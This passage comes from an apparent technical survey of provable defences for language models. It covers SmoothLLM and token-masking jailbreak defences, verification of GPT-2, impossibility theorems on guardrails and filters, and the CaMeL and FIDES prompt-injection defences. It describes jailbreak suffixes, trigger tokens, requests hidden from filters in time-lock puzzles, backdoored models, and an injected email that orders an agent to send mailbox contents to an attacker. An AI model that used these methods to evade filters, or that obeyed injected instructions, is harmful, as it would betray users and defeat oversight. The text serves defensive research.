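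*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the example of a 240-character prompt ending in a 100-character suffix. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of the prompt, an average of 10 of them in the suffix. If k, the number of suffix changes needed to stop the attack, is 8, then 86% of copies receive enough changes. At least 86% of copies are then harmless on average, and a vote among ten copies fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

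The assumption didn't hold when tested. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, then levelled off at about 1.3%. The fitted curve is 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed. Replacing a run of consecutive characters instead gave a curve that levelled off at 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker assumption, that a suffix with at least k changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. For k = 6, they read ε = 5% off the curve. In the same example, 98% of copies have at least six changed characters in the suffix. Each copy is then harmless with a probability of at least 93%, and a vote among ten copies raises this above 99.99%.

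This calculation requires every suffix to fail on at least 95% of sufficiently altered copies, but the measured 5% is an average over many attacks. The average would be the same if one suffix in twenty survived every alteration and the others survived none. Voting would not stop that suffix, and an attacker would look for one like it. The experiments also cover only known attacks. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as those from the PAIR attack, withstand more changed characters than GCG's suffixes do.

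SmoothLLM's guarantee covers more than a filter's because it applies to the answers the model gives with voting. But it depends on an assumption that failed in tests, and the repaired version is an estimate for the attacks tried rather than a certificate.

### Hiding part of the prompt

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens instead of changing characters. Their system always keeps the developer's instructions and the chat formatting, which the attacker can't alter. It shows the model a random subset of the user's tokens, records whether the model refuses or complies, and takes a vote over 100,000 such subsets. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on partly hidden prompts so that it could handle missing tokens.

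As in the proof for randomly deleted words, the attack can't affect subsets that contain none of the replaced tokens. If a random subset avoids all of them with probability ρ, the attack can cut the winning side's lead by at most 2(1 − ρ), so it can't change the winner if the lead is larger than that.

The published theorem instead requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, which is 1 less than the correct threshold. The proof derives the correct condition but then misstates it, and the certification algorithm uses the wrong version. The error makes most of the reported certificates invalid. In the recommended setting, each subset contains 70% of the user's tokens. Suppose the model refuses on every subset. The attacker then replaces one token with a trigger that makes the model comply whenever the trigger is visible. The trigger appears in 70% of subsets, so compliance wins the vote. The published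 condition would have certified this prompt, since it requires a lead of only 0.4.

The next table compares the reported results with the largest number of replaced tokens that the correct condition can allow, even if the vote is unanimous. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median of certified edits | Most edits the proof supports |
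|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

The proof also compares prompts of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not added ones, even though the stated threat model includes insertions. It therefore does not cover a GCG suffix, which adds tokens to the prompt.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the method cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% of tokens kept. This is an empirical result, though the improvement may well be real. With the correct condition, the method can certify the model's decision to refuse against a few replaced tokens, but it loses much of its accuracy. A defender could avoid this loss by using the partly hidden prompts only to decide whether to refuse and letting the model answer from the full prompt, but the certificate would then cover only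 the refusal filter.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

The goal of formal verification is to bound the outputs of the transformer itself. A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Each attention layer then computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers derived from both. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average information across tokens.

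Both steps are hard for a verifier that tracks ranges. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the two ranges as if they were unrelated gives −1 to 1. In attention, both factors of a score depend on the same text, and the verifier ignores this kind of dependence in every layer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for softmax. Suppose a verifier has proved that three attention weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. If it uses only these ranges, it cannot rule out that the second weight equals the first. But softmax weights sum to 1, and the lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

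*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises exactly over softmax once the verifier has a range for each score, but it doesn't tighten the ranges. It also surveys the guarantees for large language models and finds that they cover a filter or other wrapper, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of the system's actions, but not the transformer's worst-case behaviour.

Even small transformers are hard to verify. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool left more than a third of the properties unproved for two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The competition's sentence classifier is smaller still, and Ladner and colleagues list it as an ordinary ReLU network with 30 inputs. The verifier receives 30 numbers that represent a sentence, so the proof does not cover the step from words to numbers.

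### Proofs about GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a much larger model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They represented the possible values inside the network by polynomials, which preserve the link between the two factors of a score, and added the condition that attention weights sum to 1. For deeper layers, they approximated all earlier layers by one linear function around the original input and added an allowance for the error.

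Much of their work concerns attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. For each head, they try to prove that the token with the largest weight stays the same when every number in every embedding may change by up to ε. One head in GPT-2's first layer is known for tracking repeated words. They proved this for that head on all 60 test sentences with a repeated name at ε = 0.0005, on 95% of them at 0.001 and on none at 0.002.

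The table below gives their overall rates. The last column is the share of cases in which their attacks found no change, so no sound method could certify a larger share.

| Model and property | ε | Reported as certified | Not broken by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first-layer attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second-layer attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second-layer attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
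| GPT-2, next token | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each of its inputs took about 45 minutes. The 90% rate for the next token comes from comparing the model's choice with only the 20 tokens that were most likely at the start. Comparing it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens lowers the rate to 40%.

Only the first-layer results are strict proofs. For the other rows, Zhang and colleagues estimated the approximation error from samples and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor, which was 2 for the next-token test. They also proved a limit on the error, but it is much looser and they didn't use it for these figures. Their attacks found no false certificate in 450 tests across two models. That is good evidence, but samples can miss the worst error, just as attacks can miss an adversarial example.

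### Embedding balls and real text

An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding produced by replacing a token. The ball around a sentence's embeddings therefore contains no other sentence, and the certificate covers no attack that anyone could type. Paraphrases lie much further away than the nearest token replacement. In a test on BERT-tiny, a small text model, Zhang and colleagues found that five paraphrases of one sentence spread over a range up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball.

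A larger ball would not solve the problem, because distance between embeddings is a poor measure of meaning. It would contain many points that match no text, and could include words with a different meaning while still missing some paraphrases.

Researchers can instead build the region from real text. *NLP Verification* (2024) compares several shapes drawn around groups of sentence embeddings. Boxes are easy to compute but contain much empty space, while convex hulls, the tightest convex shapes around the points, take too much computation. Zonotopes, boxes with slanted sides, fall in between. On a medical dataset, α,β-CROWN verified 88.4% of the regions drawn as rotated boxes, while a different verifier succeeded on 55.7% of those drawn as zonotopes. The choice of verifier probably mattered more here than the tightness of the shape.

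In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) enclose each token's synonyms in a convex hull, where the earlier method for synonym swaps used a box. Current verifiers can't carry such a region through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff start again at each layer with a region built from the internal states that altered sentences produce. Each of their proofs covers a single layer, and together they don't prove anything about the whole model.

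They use these regions to check tools for reading a model's internal state. Such a tool translates the state into a short list of features with human-readable labels, which an auditor could scan for signs of a dangerous request. Using a verifier while retraining one of these tools for GPT-2 cut the proven upper limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to stay in place when words were replaced with synonyms.

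Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases, and no verifier can certify stability where a counterexample exists. But a different next token is not necessarily a mistake, since different words naturally follow "large" and "big". Without a formula for which behaviour should stay the same, the stability property being proved can just as easily be too strict as too weak.

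### Checking every string

A verifier could avoid embeddings and work directly with strings. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to test every allowed string, because any string it skips could break the rule. For 20 free tokens, that means 10⁹⁴ tests. Erase-and-check avoids this exhaustive testing because its answer for a prompt with a suffix depends on an answer the filter has already given for the original prompt.

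Agarwal and colleagues want to replace the model with a weighted automaton, a simple machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads each token and multiplies numbers along the way. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties. The conversion has two steps:

1. Rewrite attention as a running calculation. The weighted average at a given position needs only the total of the weights and the average so far, and both can be updated one token at a time. This step is exact.
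2. Build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and fill in the model's output for each combination. Compressing the table gives an automaton that approximates the model.

The conversion covers a transformer with a single attention layer, and the table includes only beginnings and endings up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even a two-token limit gives 2.5 billion rows.

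A statistical test then checks whether the automaton and the model produce nearly the same distribution of texts. The test limits the total difference over all strings, so the two can still disagree completely on a string that is rare enough. An attacker can choose such a string, even if ordinary users might never type it.

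## What do the impossibility proofs about language-model safeguards show?

Certificates for language models cover very little so far. Several researchers use mathematical proofs to argue that this will never change much, because no safeguard can stop every attack. Most of the theorems are correct, but each one holds for a particular definition of a safeguard, and people often draw much broader conclusions.

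### No checker is right about every program

AI agents often act by writing and running programs. Suppose a gatekeeper reads each program first and decides whether it would ever perform a forbidden action, such as deleting a database. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no gatekeeper can answer correctly for every program. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for every program.

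Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the proof through self-reference. If a perfect verifier existed, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if it is classified as safe and behaves well if it is classified as unsafe. The verifier would be wrong either way, so a perfect verifier cannot exist.

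*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that the failure is one-sided for prohibitions. Running an unsafe program for long enough always exposes it, but no procedure can eventually confirm every safe one. One short example program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying that this program is safe means proving Goldbach's conjecture.

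Similar limits apply to filters on a language model's output. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume that the model can produce every finite string. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, a perfect filter could be used to decide whether any given string is forbidden, by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce the string and checking whether the filter blocks it. When no algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a table of corrections could fix any finite number of errors.

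An algorithm can check whether an output contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would ever delete a file. A filter can still block every program that would delete a file if it also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. The simplest such filter blocks everything. The theorem doesn't take into account how often each string occurs, so it sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use.

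### Why programs built for checking escape

Rice's theorem is about a checker that must handle any program, but a developer can choose to run a program that is easier to check. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, testing all 2^L inputs settles any question about its answers. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this to be practical, but the problem is decidable and only slow to solve, like the exact verification of image classifiers.

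They recommend building AI systems from parts that already have proofs, or adding a judge program that replaces any answer it rejects with a fixed, approved one. If the model always finishes running, the combined system's output is guaranteed to pass the judge, so the only difficulty left is writing a judge that recognises harm.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that this works for only one system at a time. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no single method can certify a property across all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified, which is all that the developer of a fixed model needs. The objection is stronger for a system that keeps rewriting itself, since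 no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. Even then, an operator could refuse every rewrite that comes without a proof, though this would block some harmless ones.

A time limit of T steps also makes checking possible, because the gatekeeper can run each program for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any verdict on that program reached well before the limit is wrong. Faster gatekeepers must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

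Rejecting programs that can't be proved safe is often good enough. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and excludes every program it must refuse. Any other program can be on the list or not. The eBPF verifier, for example, screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

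Among 2.2 million random programs, excluding those whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. This test gives little assurance against an attacker, who can write a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129.

Some papers claim far more than Rice's theorem supports. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible", partly because checking safety is hard in the worst case and partly because safe policies have zero volume among all policies. Neither reason is enough. Exact verification of neural networks is also hard in the worst case, yet the best verifiers solve most competition problems. Orthogonal matrices have zero volume among all matrices, but LipNeXt's designers built them into every block.

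### Does Gödel's theorem defeat every guardrail?

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which contains the proof, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns how far a string can be compressed.

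A million zeros have a short description, because a tiny program can print them. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The argument shows that proofs of this are mostly out of reach:

1. Take a checker that accepts only valid proofs of true statements. Suppose it accepts a proof that some forbidden prompt x cannot be printed by any program of a million bits or fewer.
2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts such a proof.
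3. This program consists of the checker, a fixed search routine and the number one million. If the first two take 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020, since writing the number takes only 20.
4. A program of about 10,020 bits therefore prints a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.
5. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, each of which prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is therefore true but has no proof that the checker accepts.

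This argument about compression is sound, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The unprovable statement is that x has no short description, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether x is forbidden. The paper gives "x is forbidden" as an example of what a checker might verify, but the proof uses the statement about compression instead. The proof also takes every x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrail has already stopped all of them.

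The theorem can hold even when no attack gets through. If a guard refuses every prompt, then all prompts are forbidden and no attack succeeds. The theorem still holds, because some prompts have no short description and the checker cannot prove that they have none. The same can be true of a useful guard. If the policy forbids exactly those prompts that contain a certain word, a simple text search enforces it perfectly, and the theorem still holds.

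Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version claims that there is a true statement the checker cannot verify, and its proof has two cases. In the first, every forbidden prompt has a short program that prints it, so the statement about compression is false for every forbidden prompt. The proof counts this case as a success because the checker does not verify the statement. But a checker ought to reject false statements, so this case provides no true statement that the checker fails to verify. In the second case, the argument works only for checkers that are short enough. Because the number of prompts is finite, a checker could in principle store every correct answer in a table. That table would take far more than a million bits, so step 4 would no longer produce a contradiction.

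Nobody appears to have published a reply. The closest valid result is a theorem by Amer and colleagues, which requires a policy that no algorithm can decide and does not rule out a guard that blocks too much.

NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails continuously and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is sensible, and the long record of broken defences supports it better than Gödel's theorem does.

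### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. Every prompt has a score for how badly the model behaves in response, and prompts below a threshold are safe. They prove that a wrapper cannot have all of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Preserved utility:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
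- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt scores below the threshold.

The theorem assumes that the score also changes continuously and that the prompts form a connected space, meaning one that is all in one piece. It is easiest to prove when a continuous path leads from a safe prompt to an unsafe one:

1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The score starts below 0.5 and ends above it, so it must equal 0.5 somewhere along the path. Let z be the first such point.
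2. Every point on the path before z is safe, so the wrapper leaves it unchanged.
3. These points come arbitrarily close to z. A continuous wrapper that leaves all of them in place must leave z in place too.
4. The model therefore receives z, which scores exactly 0.5 and not less.

The researchers checked the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. This shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real prompts and wrappers satisfy those assumptions.

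The failure may also be harmless. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, and each number is its own score. A wrapper that lowers every number above 0.5 to 0.5 is continuous and leaves safe prompts alone. It counts as incomplete only because some of its outputs score exactly 0.5, and safe prompts must score below 0.5. If the model politely refuses at the threshold, those outputs do no harm, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. A defender who wants a margin can lower everything above 0.4 to 0.4, but this also alters the safe prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. In more dimensions there may be no continuous wrapper of this kind, for instance when the safe prompts form a ring around the unsafe ones.

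A stronger theorem gives conditions under which some prompts stay above the threshold. Suppose the wrapper magnifies distances by at most a factor of K. Since it leaves z unchanged, it moves a prompt at distance r from z by at most (K + 1)r. If each unit of movement lowers the score by at most ℓ, rewriting the prompt lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. Any prompt that scores more than 0.5 + ℓ(K + 1)r is therefore still unsafe after rewriting.

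No such prompts exist if the score changes as fast in the wrapper's direction as in the steepest one. In the number example, K and ℓ are both 1, so a number would have to exceed 0.5 + 2r, but it only reaches 0.5 + r. The theorem therefore applies to wrappers that move prompts in directions where the score falls slowly.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, with one axis for how indirect a prompt is and the other for how strongly it appeals to authority. The wrapper they tested moved points on the map almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. A discontinuous wrapper that could move each cell by up to eight steps left no cell above the threshold.

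Text does not meet the theorem's assumptions as it stands, because two different prompts differ by at least one character and no continuous path connects them. One response in the paper is to draw a continuous surface through the scores of known prompts. The theorem then applies to the surface, but the point z may lie between actual prompts, in which case no user could type it.

The other response is a theorem that treats prompts as separate points. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s, then u and s both come out as s. An auditor who sees only the rewritten prompts can't tell which one arrived, but replacing u with s is also how the wrapper protects the model.

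The paper itself lists many exempt defences, including safety training, changes to model architecture, blocklists and other classifiers with sharp boundaries, output filters, combinations of defences, adaptive thresholds, human review, and any system that may reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. Most deployed filters can reject prompts, and so can erase-and-check.

### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

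Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) study models without a filter in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They summarise their result as showing that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Their theorem requires more than a nonzero chance of the behaviour.

The proofs treat the model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. The bad component starts with a weight of α, which may be tiny. As the model reads a prompt, the weights shift towards whichever component makes that text more likely. Suppose the text favours the bad component by an average factor of e^β per sentence. With β = 5 the factor is about 150, so five sentences can overcome a starting weight of one in a billion.

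The theorem shows that a prompt of (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β sentences is long enough, where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score must come to the bad component's. Scores run from −1 to 1. The table uses ε = 0.01 and rounds up to whole sentences. Wolf and colleagues consider values of β from 5 to 20 plausible for the Llama models they tested.

| Starting weight of the bad component | β = 5 | β = 20 |
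|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4 | 1 |
| One in a billion | 6 | 2 |
| One in a trillion | 7 | 2 |

Making the bad component a million times rarer therefore adds only about three sentences to the prompt an attacker needs at β = 5. Generating 1,000 answers and returning the best one adds less than two. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt helps more, because the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count in favour of the good component.

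These results assume that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from the good component's however long the prompt becomes. Both assumptions are strong, and a non-zero probability of bad behaviour guarantees neither. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 999 times in 1,000, at random and regardless of how the user words them. An attacker could succeed by asking repeatedly, but no prompt would raise the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt above one in 1,000. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because its bad answers don't come from a component that context can strengthen.

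Experiments suggest but do not establish that real models resemble the mixture. Nobody can extract the true components, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to behave badly and used the result as a stand-in for the bad component. The original model's behaviour shifted towards the stand-in's after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicts, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They tested disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which may be easier to bring out than dangerous instructions.

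They also found that β was about five times larger after safety training than before. They conjecture that training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

The theorem does not cover a separate filter that can refuse to return any answer, unlike choosing the best of 1,000 answers, which always returns one even if all of them are bad. It also would not apply if training removed the bad component entirely, and it might not apply to methods that adjust the model's internal state as it runs, which the paper recommends.

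### What cryptography can hide from a filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove as their main theorem that some models have no effective prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model itself. For any varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter cannot tell from the innocent ones. The filter may query the model during development, but it never has access to the model's internals.

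The key step in the proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set sequence of computations. Extra processors don't help because each computation depends on the one before. The model has enough time to recover a request hidden this way, but the filter does not. The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.

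The impossibility result holds only if the filter has less computing time than the model, because a filter that could run as long as the model could also recover the request. Ball and colleagues reply that a defender with a trustworthy filter that powerful would hardly need the untrusted model. This reply is less convincing when the filter only has to recognise harmful requests and the model has to write excellent answers, since a defender might well pay to run both.

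Two further theorems do not require a faster model. They cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. But they assume that the model has a deliberate back door, which the attacker uses through either a secret shared with the model or a public key whose private half only the model holds.

Allowing the filter to rewrite prompts does not necessarily help. The argument relies on watermarks, which are hidden patterns that survive editing. If a suitable watermark survives every edit the filter may make, a harmful request can survive too. But no watermark of this kind has yet been fully proved to work, and the result would not apply to a filter that rewrites more heavily than the watermark can withstand.

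For every model M, the theorem about output filters constructs a second model and a measure of harm. The second model takes about as long to run as M, and its outputs are harmful by this measure. Yet no efficient filter can tell them from M's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof defines harm so that detecting it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Some real harms may be a little like this, such as one Ball and colleagues mention, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Instructions that a person can read and follow are different, because a filter can read them too, and the researchers agree that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. This also limits the theorem about prompts, because an output filter can still block plainly harmful instructions that the model writes in response to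 a hidden request.

All these theorems show only that some model defeats the filters. The model in the main theorem contains a special routine for recovering hidden requests, which developers need not include. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but they say contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, an attacker used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A capable model might also learn to recover hidden requests without being designed to.

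The theorems therefore rule out a filter that protects every model without any knowledge of its internals. A developer who can access the weights and influence what the model learns faces an easier problem, and none of these proofs shows that it is unsolvable.

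## Can the system around a language model carry the guarantee?

The theorems about filters concern the text that enters and leaves a language model, but a developer can also limit the actions that text triggers. This matters most for agents, which are language models with access to tools that, for example, search a mailbox, send a message or run a command. The model only requests a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. If that software blocks certain calls, they stay blocked even when an attacker fully controls the model's output.

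### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads while working for someone else. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a summary of recent emails about a project. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and may follow the instructions in both.

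Researchers at companies that build agents do not expect better training or attack detectors to provide guarantees. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, who include researchers at Google and IBM, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model (*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025). Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, want deterministic guarantees for critical uses such as banking and medicine. NIST advises preparing to limit the damage from successful attacks, which assumes that some will succeed. These are judgements about today's technology, and none of the theorems about filters shows that a model must obey instructions it finds in data.

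Some recent models resist the standard attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They warn that the attacks may have been weak, since large-scale tests with adaptive attacks have broken every frontier model included.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. The privileged model plans the task and never sees untrusted data. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan.

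Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward the newest password-reset email to the stranger's address. CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, but no calendar entries. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John.
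2. The interpreter reads the calendar and stores the entries as a value. It attaches labels that record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model formats the entries. Even if the hidden instruction fools it completely, it can't open or send an email, so it can only return the wrong text. The interpreter gives that text the labels of everything that went into it.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. A policy might require that the address come from a trusted source and that its owner be allowed to read the contents. John's address came from the user, so the email goes out if John may see the calendar. If the plan had taken the address from the invitation, the interpreter would have blocked the call.

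The password-reset email is safe because no line of the program opens the mailbox. The stranger can still change the schedule that John receives.

### What the proofs cover

The main property, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The argument resembles the one for masking an image patch. The privileged model receives the same text with or without the attack, so the attacker can't influence the program, and the interpreter runs only that program. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches runs.

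Guaranteeing where information can go is harder, and CaMeL has no proof that it does this. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in how it tracks information. Suppose a program sets two variables, "rich" and "temp", to true. If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, it sets "temp" to false. If "temp" is still true, it sets "rich" to false. So "rich" ends up true exactly when the balance is high. But CaMeL updates a variable's label only when an assignment runs, and when the balance is high, the program skips the assignment that would change "rich". The label stays public, so CaMeL allows the program to send an email that reveals the secret. The attacker doesn't write the program, so the practical risk seems small. The other leak comes from rerunning failed programs. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of the secret, so enough runs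 can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents that closes these gaps, and checked its main theorem in Lean. Under this theorem, a form of noninterference, changing the secret data doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. An agent written in the language withstood all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks. The two failures don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because it rules out certain flows of information, not every outcome that a benchmark counts as a successful attack.

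Full noninterference would forbid some useful agents. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, and so reveals private data on purpose. He therefore requires only that an injection leak nothing beyond what the same plan would leak with a model that ignores injections. He proved that an agent meets this condition if its monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing. The defence also severely limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to it.

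### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, along with attacks hidden in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower rate from a rerun that used adapted code and also covered two rival systems.

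| System | Successful attacks (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, and from 12.9% to 0.2% on average over five models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which plan better and write programs that anticipate more of what can happen.

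Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without the policy checks in step 4. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's completion rate on the banking tasks halved when the checks were turned on. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the time it takes to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model.

### Labels and design patterns

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, chooses each step as it goes and relies on labels attached to data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. One policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

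In a simple agent with these policies, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted and blocks most later actions. FIDES instead puts the email in a variable that the planner can pass on without reading. With GPT-4o, the policies cut successful injections against the simple agent from 152 to zero, and FIDES also had none. The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that each version completed.

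| Setting | Simple agent, no policies | Simple agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policies let many travel tools use untrusted data, so hiding that data only made the tasks harder. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

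Costa and colleagues proved a property weaker than noninterference. It stops the agent from copying secrets to a public place, but an observer may still learn something about them from the order of the agent's tool calls.

CaMeL and FIDES both follow a principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state for agents in general: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Their paper describes six design patterns that apply this principle.

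| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call |
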